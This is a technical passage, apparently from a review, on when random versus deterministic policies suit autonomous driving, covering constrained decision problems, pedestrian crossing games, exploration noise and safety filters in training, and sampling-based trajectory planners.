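Random choices can also help a controller that has complete information, if it must keep harm within a limit. Suppose a delivery company has two driving policies. The fast one earns 10 per trip with a collision risk of 0.03, and the slow one earns 4 with a risk of 0.01. (Real risks are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The company must keep the average risk at or below 0.02.

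If it has to use the same policy on every trip, it must choose the slow one and earn 4. If it tosses a coin before each trip, it earns 7 on average with an average risk of exactly 0.02. The solid in the geometric proof shows why randomness helps. The risk limit cuts off part of the solid, creating new corners partway along the old edges. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge, and the best policy may be at one of these corners.

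But half the trips exceed the limit. In 10,000 trips, the company should expect about 150 collisions on the 5,000 fast trips and 50 on the 5,000 slow ones. A passenger who gets in before the coin toss faces a risk of 0.02, but once the coin has come up "fast", the company knowingly sends out a car with a risk of 0.03. The company tosses the coin only once per trip, so the car does not behave erratically on the way, and McMahan's objection to a car that randomly changes lanes does not apply to this kind of mixing.

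The advantage also depends on having only two policies to choose from. If the reward rises linearly with speed and the risk rises with the square of speed, a fixed speed halfway between the two policies' speeds earns 7 with a risk of about 0.0187, which is safer than the coin toss. Mixing is more useful when there is no option in between, as with two separate routes.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the problem to limiting only the average cost. In their example, a rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels, and its expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. Before entering, the rover receives a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time. The expected cost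 of tunnel A rises to 8 if the reading indicates rocks and falls to 2 if it doesn't. The best policy under the average limit enters tunnel A even when the reading indicates rocks, because the average of 8 and 2 is 5.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The policy in this example is deterministic, so forbidding random policies would not prevent it. Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit at every point in a run, to the expected total cost given everything the controller has observed and done so far. The rover would then have to avoid tunnel A after a bad reading.

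Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies this stricter rule, at least one of the best such policies is deterministic. The limit now applies after each random draw as well as before it, so every action a policy might draw has to be acceptable on its own. The controller can therefore always take the one with the highest expected reward. In the delivery example, the rule would forbid the fast policy once the coin had come up "fast", and the company would earn 4 per trip instead of 7. On their benchmark problems, policies under the stricter rule earned rewards competitive with those under the average limit.

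### Limits that apply at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study an even stricter limit, under which a vehicle's accumulated cost must stay within its budget at every moment of every run. Their main example is fuel. They prove that for every random policy that respects such a limit, some deterministic policy also respects it and earns at least as much. If a random policy never breaks the limit, none of the actions it might draw can break it, so the controller can again pick the most rewarding one.

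The deterministic policy has to track how much has been used so far. Suppose an electric van has 10 units of charge and uses 3 or 7 of them, depending on traffic, before it reaches a junction. From there, the fast road takes 5 units and the slow road 2. If the policy tracks the charge used, the van can take the fast road after using 3 units and the slow road after using 7. Otherwise it must always take the slow road, because any chance of choosing the fast one could leave it stranded. McMahan and Zhu add the total used so far to the controller's input and remove any action that could exceed the limit. This leaves an ordinary problem without constraints, for which a deterministic policy is enough.

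This works well for fuel and battery charge but not for collisions. If other drivers' mistakes give every policy some small chance of a collision, no policy can guarantee zero collisions and the problem has no solution. A designer who has to accept some collision risk must state the limit as a probability, and must again choose whether it applies to the average over all trips or to each trip.

Rozada and colleagues claim that deterministic policies lose nothing in continuous problems, even with a limit on average cost. The claim rests on work by Feinberg and Piunovskiy and requires that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In a vehicle with continuous measurements, gusts and other disturbances usually ensure this, since the car almost never has exactly the same position and speed twice. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination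 of average reward and average cost that random policies can.

The delivery company, for example, could send the car out fast if the sixth decimal of its starting position is even and slow if it is odd. This rule is deterministic, but about half the trips are fast, so the company still earns 7 on average with an average risk of 0.02, and half the trips still exceed the limit. The theorem shows that a continuous problem with an average limit does not need random actions, but the resulting policy can be just as objectionable as the coin toss. This rule would also be hard for a neural network to represent, because neighbouring positions require opposite decisions.

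### What a fixed policy costs to compute

Requiring a deterministic policy can make a constrained problem much harder to solve. When the constraint limits an average and there are finitely many states, a computer can find the best random policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The number of deterministic policies can be enormous, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

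McMahan notes that the same is true for most common types of limit. Even finding one acceptable deterministic policy is NP-hard with a single limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, or with two limits of the other types. For limits that apply at every moment, McMahan and Zhu prove the difficulty by comparison with the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. At each time step the controller takes or leaves one item, and taking it adds to both the reward and the accumulated cost. The control problem is therefore hard even with one state and two actions.

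These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that respects the limit and comes within a chosen error ε of the best reward. For rewards of a fixed size, its running time grows at most as

H⁷ S⁵ A / ε³

where H is the number of time steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but doubling the number of steps still multiplies the bound by 128. For ten seconds of driving at 20 Hz with 1,000 states, H⁷S⁵ alone is more than 10³¹. Methods such as C-PG and D-PGPD avoid listing the states and rely instead on assumptions about the shape of the problem, which a real road may not satisfy.

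### Negotiating at a crossing

The theorem for fully observed problems also assumes that the world responds only to the car's actions. But pedestrians and other drivers respond to what they expect the car to do, and their expectations depend on its policy. In game theory, which studies such situations, a policy that draws its action at random is called a mixed strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

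Suppose that a pedestrian and a car arrive at an unmarked crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. The table shows what each loses, in seconds of delay or the equivalent, with the pedestrian's loss first:

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0 and 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. It has two equilibria without randomness, in which one side always goes and the other always yields, and a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random. If the car goes with probability p, the pedestrian expects to lose 1,000p by going and p + 2(1 − p) by yielding. These losses are equal at p = 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. If both sides go with this probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy.

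Both then go at once and collide in about one encounter in 250,000. On average, each side also loses almost 2 seconds per encounter, nearly as much as if both always waited. If the pedestrian always went first, the pedestrian would lose nothing and the car would lose 1 second. In this game, a fixed rule that both sides know is better for both than the mixed equilibrium.

Mixing can help because a car that always yields may hardly move on a busy street. Once pedestrians learn that it always stops, they can step out every time. If its chance of going were instead slightly above 0.2%, the pedestrian in the table would do better to wait.

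Real encounters allow more than one decision. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes the sequential chicken model, which Fox and colleagues published in 2018. A car and a pedestrian approach an unsignalled crossing, and each repeatedly chooses whether to slow down or continue. The game can have several equilibria, so the model includes a method for selecting one. Camara and colleagues later fitted the model's single adjustable parameter to laboratory experiments in which pedestrians played the game. According to *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), the model can also explain how pedestrians behaved towards a physical autonomous vehicle in a controlled experiment. These findings are useful for predicting what people will do, but they do not show that a car should choose at random.

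Small changes to the game can remove the mixed equilibria. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyses a crossing game that includes the pedestrian's unease about stepping into the road. As the unease grows, the equilibria in which the pedestrian crosses with positive probability disappear, eventually leaving only one, in which the pedestrian waits.

The order of moves also matters. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the pedestrian first decides whether to step out, and the car then decides whether to brake. The pedestrian in the paper's example needs about 2.67 seconds to cross, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 37 m. The paper solves the game backwards from the car's decision. If a pedestrian is already in the road and the car has room to stop, braking is clearly better, and a pedestrian who expects this can cross. Unless two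 options are exactly equal, this method gives each side a single best action.

### Objections to an unpredictable car

A small chance that the car will go deters pedestrians only if the car sometimes does go when it could have yielded. The car would then endanger the people who respond least to the threat, such as a child who runs into the road or someone who has not seen the car. The table assumes that every pedestrian knows the odds and weighs them correctly.

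The mixed equilibrium is also a poor guide for a designer because each side's probability of going depends on the other side's losses. The car goes 0.2% of the time because that rate leaves the pedestrian indifferent between going and yielding. If the designers became more concerned about collisions and set the car's loss from one at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the pedestrian would go only 0.02% of the time in the new equilibrium, but the car would still go 0.2% of the time.

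The action noise left over from training would not provide a suitable mixed strategy either. Making twenty small random changes a second to the acceleration is different from making one random choice about whether to yield, and it could make the car's behavior harder to predict. A car can negotiate without randomness by slowing early when it is going to yield, or by edging forward when it has priority and enough room to stop. With traffic lights and priority rules, both sides know in advance who goes first.

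Unpredictability is valuable when somebody wants to harm the vehicle and gains from predicting what it will do. If a security van always takes the same one of two roads, robbers can wait there. If it chooses by coin toss, they will pick the wrong road half the time. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing, however, both want to avoid a collision, so each is safer when the other can tell what it will do.

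## Exploration in training: its dangers and the margins it teaches

Even if the deployed car takes no random actions, it needs them in training to find out which actions work. The crashes that exploration causes are harmless in a simulator, but on a real vehicle somebody has to prevent them. Exploration also affects the finished policy. A car trained with noisy steering may learn to keep further from a barrier, and may keep that distance after the engineer switches the noise off.

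### Learning on a private road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) reported the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. The car was a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, driven on 250 m of private road. The policy took the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle as input, and output a new steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over, so the policy learned to drive as far as it could without a takeover.

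The learning algorithm was DDPG, whose policy is deterministic. In training, the car added Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise x to each action:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here εₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, σ scales each new push, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average μ. In Kendall and colleagues' simulator, θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4 worked best. With μ = 0, each noise value keeps 40% of the previous one, and the long-run standard deviation is 0.4/√(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.44, almost half the distance from straight ahead to the steering limit. For the real car, they adjusted the noise until the car behaved much as it had in simulation.

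They describe "a direct trade-off between noise utility and comfort of the safety driver". Noise that is small and returns quickly to its average is easier for the driver to anticipate, while larger noise covers more situations. Lowering θ from 0.6 to 0.1 would double the standard deviation to 0.92, and a push would take 22 steps instead of three to fade below a tenth of its size. Comfort also affects safety, because a driver who cannot tell a harmless random swerve from a failing policy must either take over early, which cuts the run short, or risk taking over too late.

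The driver could take over with the steering wheel, the pedals, a mode switch or an emergency stop. The computer then updated the network for about 25 seconds while the driver returned the car to the lane. If a run ended for another reason, such as someone else needing the road, an "undo" command removed the run from training. Test runs used the policy without noise or further learning.

A policy that worked directly from pixels trained for 37 minutes, in 35 runs totaling 299 m, and then needed one takeover when tested on the 250 m road. A policy that received a compressed version of the image trained for 15 minutes, in 11 runs, and needed no takeovers in its test. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed led to 11 takeovers, and random actions led to 34. These are the best results for each method, and the tests used the same empty road as the training.

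The noise probably stayed close to full strength until the test. In the simulator it halved every 250 runs, and at that rate it would have shrunk by only 3% over 11 runs. A safety driver could contain such noise because any run ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. If the driver takes a second to react, the car travels 2.8 m at that speed, compared with 25 m at 90 km/h.

### Takeovers as training data

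In Kendall and colleagues' method, a takeover only ended the run, and the algorithm did not learn from what the driver did next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, recorded the driver's correction and trained on it. Their method, H-DSAC, uses no reward for speed or progress. When the driver overrides the car, the critic learns a value of +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the action the policy proposed. Training then passes these values back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a rejected proposal ten steps later gets a value of about −0.90, ignoring the entropy term that keeps the policy exploring.

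The policy therefore learns the driver's safety margins. If the driver intervenes whenever the car comes within a metre of a cyclist, the policy learns to avoid getting that close, but if the driver always waits until the gap is half a metre, little in the policy's training teaches it to stay further away.

Li and colleagues trained a vehicle this way on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten decisions a second. They report this as about two hours, but it works out to almost 2.8. Takeovers were frequent in the first 10,000 steps and rose again at around 50,000, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed the route without help. It later drove a second route it had not trained on, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. Li and colleagues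 do not report the number of test runs or interventions, so the failure rate is unknown.

In the simulator, H-DSAC had 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps. SAC, which had no human supervisor, had about 7,900 in a million steps, or about 12 times as many per step. The supervisor drove for 30% of H-DSAC's steps. A person who drove for all 50,000 steps had 23 collisions, so supervised exploration was only somewhat more dangerous than human driving in this simulator. In tests on new maps, H-DSAC reached its destination in 83% of runs, with 0.31 crashes per run, compared with 73% and 1.00 for SAC.

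The same group also looked for a way to continue exploring after the supervisor has left. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the policy learned from the driver as a fallback and train a copy of it on an ordinary reward. At each step, the critic estimates the mean and standard deviation of the return for each policy's proposed action. The car uses the new policy only if these estimates imply a more than 85% chance that its action is better.

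Suppose the new policy's action has an estimated return of 12 and the fallback's action has an estimated return of 10. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the new action is better is 76%, and the car uses the fallback. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 92%, and the car uses the new policy.

In simulation, this method had 36 collisions in 50,000 supervised steps and 140 in the next 950,000 unsupervised steps, so the collision rate per step fell to about a fifth. The final policy reached its destination in 91% of runs, with 0.16 crashes per run. Without the fallback, performance fell by 70% during the unsupervised stage, compared with 20% for the full method. The protection depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. The standard deviation measures how much returns vary, not how much data the critic has, so it can be small in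 a rare situation where the estimated return is badly wrong.

### Checking actions by computer

A human supervisor can be tired or slow, so other designs give the task to a second controller. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines a learning controller with one that engineers design from a physical model. The model-based controller takes over before the system reaches the limit of its safe region, because recovery takes time. For the car in its lane, the limit was an offset of 0.85 m. If designers set the takeover point at 70% of that, or about 0.6 m, the model-based controller has about a second to act before a car drifting sideways at 0.26 m/s touches the line.

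The recoveries also become training data. Ordinary driving seldom comes close to the limit, so random sampling from past experience would mostly miss these cases. Mao and colleagues use more recovery data when the system is closer to the limit. In one setting of their method, the share of recovery data in the lane example would be (y/0.85)², rounded up to whole samples. Three samples in a batch of five come from recoveries at 0.6 m, and none do at the lane centre. Their experiments used a four-legged robot and a balancing task rather than a car.

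*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAR-Flow, a system that checks each of the policy's proposals before the vehicle acts on it. In simulation, the policy proposes a target point up to 10 m ahead and up to 3.7 m to either side, and a model-based controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to reach it. Exploration therefore varies where the vehicle tries to go rather than directly varying the steering.

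Before the vehicle moves, a filter predicts its path and checks every safety margin h, such as the clearance to an obstacle:

h(next step) ≥ ρ h(this step)

With ρ = 0.8, a clearance of 2 m may shrink to 1.6 m after one step and 1.28 m after two, but the predicted clearance never reaches zero. The filter replaces any proposal that fails the check with one that passes.

The real vehicle will not follow the prediction exactly. Li and colleagues show that if the margin at each step can be smaller than the rule allows by up to ε, it can eventually fall as far as ε/(1 − ρ) below zero. An error of 2 cm per step with ρ = 0.8 gives 10 cm, so the designer would have to add at least that much clearance. The result holds only at the moments when the filter checks, and only while the filter can find a safe alternative.

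A policy behind a filter could keep proposing unsafe actions, because the filter would correct them. SOAR-Flow therefore trains the policy towards the actions the filter substitutes. A separate network predicts how much correction will be needed later, and training discourages proposals that lead to more correction.

In simulation, SOAR-Flow's average safety cost over a million training steps was 0.18, and the filter changed 0.72% of its proposed actions in tests. A simpler learner without these lessons had a training cost of 18.22, and the filter changed 37% of its proposed actions. With the filter off, the SOAR-Flow policy completed every simulated test run without a safety violation.

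For the real vehicle, Li and colleagues started from 24 human drives around obstacles and continued training on two obstacle courses. On one course, the filter changed 0.68% of the trained policy's proposals, or about four a minute at ten proposals a second. They then tested the policy in 20 trials per course, with the model-based steering but without the filter. It succeeded in every trial on the two training courses and in 19 of 20 on a new corner with two obstacles. A model-based controller without learning succeeded in 17 of 20 there, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues do not say how long the vehicle trained.

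### Kind, size and schedule of the noise

The engineer also has to choose the type, size and schedule of the noise. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein and colleagues compared white noise with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise in 14,400 training runs across six simulated tasks, four algorithms, five noise sizes and three schedules. They tested the resulting policies without action noise. None of the tasks was road driving; the closest was a toy car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

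Neither kind of noise was better overall. Correlated noise produced better policies for the toy car and a one-legged hopper, white noise produced better ones for a robot arm, and there was no significant difference on the other three tasks. The toy car needs sustained pushes, which correlated noise provides.

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise behaves very differently depending on its settings. With the settings Hollenstein and colleagues took from a popular software library, each value keeps 99.85% of the previous one. At ten decisions a second, a push would last for more than a minute, and the car would behave as if its steering were misaligned. The noise in Kendall and colleagues' simulator kept only 40% at each step, which makes it much closer to white noise. An engineer who copies the type of noise but not its settings could therefore get a very different kind of exploration.

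In five of the six tasks, the size of the noise mattered more than its type. Larger noise generally took the system into more varied situations but produced worse policies. This was clearest with the hopper, because a bad action makes it fall over and ends the run. The toy car, however, learned better with more noise. Reducing the noise linearly to zero during training gave better policies than constant noise in four of the six tasks and worse policies in one.

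Hollenstein and colleagues also limited the noise. In slightly simplified form, the action was

a = μ(s) + β clip(ε, −1, 1)

where the clipping keeps ε between −1 and 1. Their schedule lowers β, which reduces the largest possible noise as well as the typical noise. Lowering only the standard deviation of ε would make large draws rarer but leave the limit where it was.

In the lane-keeping example, steering noise of at most about 0.5° could never take the car out of its lane. If the noise limit starts at 2° and falls linearly to zero over training, it is below 0.5° for the last quarter. The noise alone then cannot push the car over the line, provided the policy corrects as well as the steering rule in that example. Early in training, the policy cannot yet do this, so the car still needs a safety driver or a filter.

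A schedule also narrows the gap between the policy evaluated in training and the deployed policy, but it can remove a safety margin that the policy learned from the noise.

### Cliff walking

A standard textbook exercise shows how exploration can teach caution. A robot moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for falling off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. In training, it chooses one of the four directions at random 10% of the time, so each step next to the cliff has a 2.5% chance of a fall.

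The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, 11 of which begin next to the cliff. With the noise on, the probability of falling during an attempt to follow it is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. Counting falls and new attempts, but ignoring other detours, the robot loses about 47 points on average before it reaches the goal. A path one row higher takes 15 steps, but only the first begins next to the cliff. By the same calculation, the robot loses about 18 points on this path.

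Two learning algorithms choose differently between these paths. Both estimate Q(s, a), the return after action a in state s, and move each estimate towards a target:

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the robot actually takes there, whether or not it is random. Suppose the estimates in a cell at the edge are −10 for going right, −12 for going up, −12 for going left and −100 for going down. Q-learning values the cell at −10, the best of the four. SARSA averages over the robot's actual choices, which gives 0.925 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−12 − 12 − 100), or about −12.4. Each cell along the edge adds another such loss, so a robot trained with SARSA learns to walk further from the cliff. With Q-learning, the robot learns the path along the edge and keeps falling while it explores.

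When the engineer switches the noise off, neither robot falls. Q-learning's path loses 13 points and SARSA's loses 15, so Q-learning produces the slightly better deployed policy despite its worse record in training.

This changes if the world itself is noisy. Suppose the deployed robot always chooses its best action, but gusts of wind replace 10% of its moves with random ones. If training had no wind, Q-learning's robot falls on about 24% of its attempts, while SARSA's robot is already on the safer path. If the wind also blew in training, Q-learning would learn to avoid the edge too, because even its best action there would sometimes lead to a fall. SARSA would then allow for both the wind and its own exploration, and might keep further from the edge than necessary.

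PPO and SAC resemble SARSA in this respect because they evaluate the policy with its noise. DDPG resembles Q-learning, and TD3 falls in between because it includes some noise in its critic's calculation. But if SARSA's exploration shrinks to zero and training continues for long enough, its estimates approach those of Q-learning and its path moves back to the edge.

The size of the learned margin depends on the training noise, which may not match the disturbances on the road. Suppose a car learns to keep three standard deviations away from a barrier. In the lane-keeping example, white steering noise of 0.3° moved the car with a standard deviation of 0.095 m, and correlated noise of the same size moved it with one of 0.34 m. The car would learn a margin of about 0.29 m with the white noise and 1.02 m with the correlated noise. If real gusts then move it with a standard deviation of 0.20 m,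 it would drift past the smaller margin about 8% of the time and the larger one almost never. The larger margin could be a nuisance on a narrow road, and neither is based on the actual gusts. An engineer who knows roughly how strong the gusts are can add them to the simulator, where they affect the margin even if the algorithm's own exploration fades to zero.

### Noise for the move from simulator to road

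Exploration endangers nobody if it stays in a simulator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained their controllers entirely in simulation, then used the policy for 67 signs on a real motorway near Nashville. But a simulator never matches the road exactly, and a policy may depend on details that are wrong in the simulator.

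Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, tested whether adding noise to the simulator helps. They trained two automated vehicles to lead groups of ordinary ones into a roundabout, once with injected noise and once without. They then ran both policies, without further training, on small vehicles in a 1:25 scale model city.

The injected noise was normally distributed and affected both actions and observations. In full-size units, it typically changed each acceleration by 0.1 m/s², a tenth of the maximum. It typically changed the observed speeds by 1.5 m/s and the observed positions of the automated vehicles by about 44 m. Both policies also drew their accelerations from a learned normal distribution. Even the policy without injected noise had therefore trained with action noise, so the experiment does not compare random actions with deterministic ones.

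In simulation, the two policies ended with almost the same reward. In the model city, the policy without injected noise caused collisions and sometimes pile-ups, and it often timed the merge badly. The policy with injected noise showed no dangerous behaviour. It consistently slowed the western group to let the northern one in first, as it had in simulation. The travel times were as follows:

| | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
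|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving model only | 15.71 | 23.99 |
| Trained without injected noise | 15.68 | 20.62 |
| Trained with injected noise | 14.81 | 18.68 |

The collisions are the most striking difference, but the figures come from only three trials of each learned policy and one of the ordinary driving model. A policy that crashed in 30% of runs would complete three trials without a crash about a third of the time. The vehicles also started from the same line-up each time, so the trials covered little variety.

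Jang and colleagues did not test the two kinds of injected noise separately, although they can teach opposite lessons. Suppose that a car removes a share K of its measured heading error at each step. With action noise n and observation noise m, the error follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − K [e(k) + m(k)] + 0.74 n(k)

where 0.74 is the effect of one degree of steering noise in the earlier example. The standard deviation of the heading error then depends on K and on the kind of noise:

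| Share of error removed per step | Action noise of 0.3° only | Observation noise of 1° only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51° | 0.23° |
| 50% | 0.26° | 0.58° |

Stronger correction keeps the car straighter under action noise, but makes it follow false readings under observation noise. Observation noise is therefore a reason to steer gently when a policy uses only its latest reading.

Errors in the simulator's dynamics, such as a missing delay or the wrong tyre grip, do not average out. Suppose a policy removes the whole heading error in one step (K = 1), which is the best response to white action noise in this model. If the real car responds one step late, the equation without noise becomes e(k+1) = e(k) − e(k−1). An error of 1° then cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0, so the car swings from side to side indefinitely. With K = 0.1, the error would die away despite the delay.

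Jang and colleagues suggest that a policy trained with noisy actions handles delay, friction and mass as if they were more noise. In this simple model, however, white action noise favours the policy that a delay disrupts, while observation noise favours a gentler one that tolerates it. The observation noise may therefore have contributed more to their result than the action noise, though only testing each separately could show this.

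A more direct remedy is to vary the simulated vehicle's dynamics. An engineer can choose a different delay, mass and tyre grip for each run and keep them fixed until the run ends, as they would be in a real car. The policy then has to work on vehicles that respond slowly and on ones that respond quickly, instead of relying on errors to cancel within a second.

Training can also use an adversary that searches for harmful disturbances, instead of drawing them at random. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chalaki and colleagues later added an adversary to the model-city method, and the resulting policy outperformed the one trained with normally distributed noise. An adversary can keep pushing in one direction or time a disturbance to do the most harm, which independent random draws seldom do.

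## Planners that draw a whole trajectory at random

The policies described so far add a small random deviation to the steering or acceleration. Many recent driving models instead generate a path several seconds long, which varies with the random numbers they sample. These models have no separate steering noise that an engineer could set to zero, so removing the randomness means choosing one of the paths the model could have generated.

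### One planning step

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example. Its planner receives a map-like image of the car's surroundings and returns 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which cover the next 3.2 seconds. Planners of this kind normally start by drawing one random number for each value in the plan, here 128. A neural network then transforms these numbers, over several passes, into a plan that suits the scene. Some planners generate several plans and choose one.

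Many planners return positions instead of commands, and a separate tracking controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. The car executes only the beginning of each plan before the planner replans from a new observation. Ceresini and colleagues' car replans 20 times a second and executes only the first of the 64 pairs.

Their network uses flow matching. In training, the computer mixes a recorded plan x with random noise z:

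xₜ = (1 − t) z + t x

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the scene, and learns to predict the direction x − z. Many pairs of x and z produce the same mixture, so the network learns their average direction. To generate a plan, the computer starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the learned directions in small steps until t = 1.

Diffusion planners also start from noise. At each pass, the network estimates the finished path, and the planner mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of noise for the next pass. Some versions draw fresh noise at every pass, so an engineer who wants repeatable output has to fix those draws as well as the starting noise.

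Token planners build the path piece by piece. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 motion tokens, each describing half a second of movement as a change in position and heading. The network gives every token a probability, the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats.

### How the draw selects a manoeuvre

Suppose recorded drivers passed an obstacle 2 m to the left of its centre half the time and 2 m to the right the other half. The plan is a single number, the offset in metres, which is +2 for left and −2 for right. A perfectly trained flow-matching model turns every positive random starting value into +2 and every negative one into −2. A larger starting value therefore does not cause a larger swerve, and 0.1 and 1.5 produce the same path.

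This takes several passes. At t = 0, the mixture is pure noise and has no information about which side the driver chose, so the learned direction points towards the average of the two sides, which is 0. A single pass from a starting draw of 0.5 ends at 0, where the path hits the obstacle. Two passes from the same draw end at 1.52 m, and ten end at 2.00 m.

A real plan contains many numbers, so the draw also affects the car's speed and exact line. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, two Nvidia models that write brief reasoning before they generate a path. In 300 ordinary scenes, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and redrew only the initial noise. Over the first four seconds, the path moved by an average of 0.68 m for one model and 0.69 m for the other. The end point moved by almost 2 m.

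For comparison, a car that accelerates 0.25 m/s² harder for four seconds ends up 2 m further along and is on average 0.67 m ahead during that time. So a new draw typically changes the path about as much as pressing the pedal slightly harder or softer. But the averages combine sideways and forward movement, and there could be a few scenes, not visible in the averages, where the path switched to a different manoeuvre.

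### Fresh draws at every replanning step

Drawing a whole trajectory at random does not make the steering shake within one plan, but the shaking can return if the planner draws new noise each time it replans. If it goes left with probability p and right otherwise, two successive plans disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With equal odds and 20 plans a second, the plan changes sides about ten times a second, and the left and right commands largely cancel, as in the roadworks example.

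Once the car has moved to one side, the planner usually becomes more likely to choose that side again. But even if it chooses that side with 95% probability, successive plans go to different sides 9.5% of the time, or nearly twice a second. Keeping the same random draw until the manoeuvre is over would remove this source of switching.

Drawing a new trajectory at each replan can also make the ride rougher when there is only one sensible manoeuvre. If the initial accelerations of successive plans differ by 0.25 m/s² and the car replans ten times a second, the jerk is 2.5 m/s³.

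### A fixed draw or the most probable token

Ceresini and colleagues always start from a list of zeros, the average of the noise distribution, so the same image always produces the same plan. In the obstacle example, if drivers went left and right equally often, zero lies exactly on the border between the two, and the perfectly trained model keeps it at zero and drives into the obstacle. If 60% of drivers went left, starting from zero leads left. Starting from −1.5 would send the car right unless more than 93% of drivers had gone left. The choice of fixed draw can therefore favor one side, and nothing in the training links any particular draw to safety.

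Fixing the initial noise also does not guarantee that successive plans agree. Ceresini and colleagues used the same initial noise for every plan. The average jerk within their plans was 0.07 m/s³, but the average jerk of the commands the car executed was 1.32 m/s³, about 19 times as high. Since the noise was constant, the difference came from changes in the input. Ceresini and colleagues suggest giving the network several successive images instead of one.

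Theodoridis and colleagues show how badly a planner can choose a trajectory when its random draw is fixed. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into camera images of real driving scenes, on the path the recorded car had driven. Each model used the same random seed with and without the object, so any change in its plan came from the object.

For every object type and distance tested, the diffusion planner ReCogDrive produced a safe plan in at most 2% of the 3,228 scenes. Inserting a crossing pedestrian shifted 35% of the plans from another model, AutoVLA, by less than 5 cm on average. At the shortest distance, even hard braking could not have prevented some collisions, but at the longer distances braking could have prevented them all. Fixing the random draw made these plans repeatable, but most of them still led to a collision.

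For a token planner, the closest equivalent is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. It picks one option, so it does not average left and right. But, like greedy selection in the video games, it can miss a reaction whose probability is split among many similar options, such as slightly different degrees of braking. It can also miss the most probable path, because a slightly less probable first token may lead to a much more probable continuation.

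### Several candidates and a scorer

Another remedy is to generate several paths at random and choose one by a rule. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fast version of DiffusionPlanner, a widely used diffusion model. The fast version generates 32 paths, and a critic trained on safety, comfort and progress scores picks one. The test used nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city traffic, with simulated cars that react to the planner.

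With a single draw, the average driving score was 79.20 out of 100. Picking one of the 32 paths at random gave 79.15, which is no improvement, as expected. Picking the path the critic rated highest gave 82.13 and raised the collision-avoidance score from 0.943 to 0.955. The benefit therefore came from the critic's ratings, which can help only when the paths differ.

Sampling more than 32 candidates brought no further gain. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the critic then tends to select paths it overrates. If 32 paths are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, the path it picks is overrated by about 2.1 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 paths, the figure is about 3.2, so the critic's errors matter more in a larger search.

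A planner can also vary its candidates systematically instead of relying on independent draws to produce, for example, a path around a slow vehicle. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) shifts the partly formed path sideways by different amounts, with larger shifts for later positions. The network then completes each path and can adapt the shift to the road and traffic. A rule-based scorer chooses among 30 such candidates.

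### Why resampling can repeat the same mistake

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of resampling with a planner that learns from its rejected proposals. All the methods in the table below use policies trained first on recorded driving and then by reinforcement learning.

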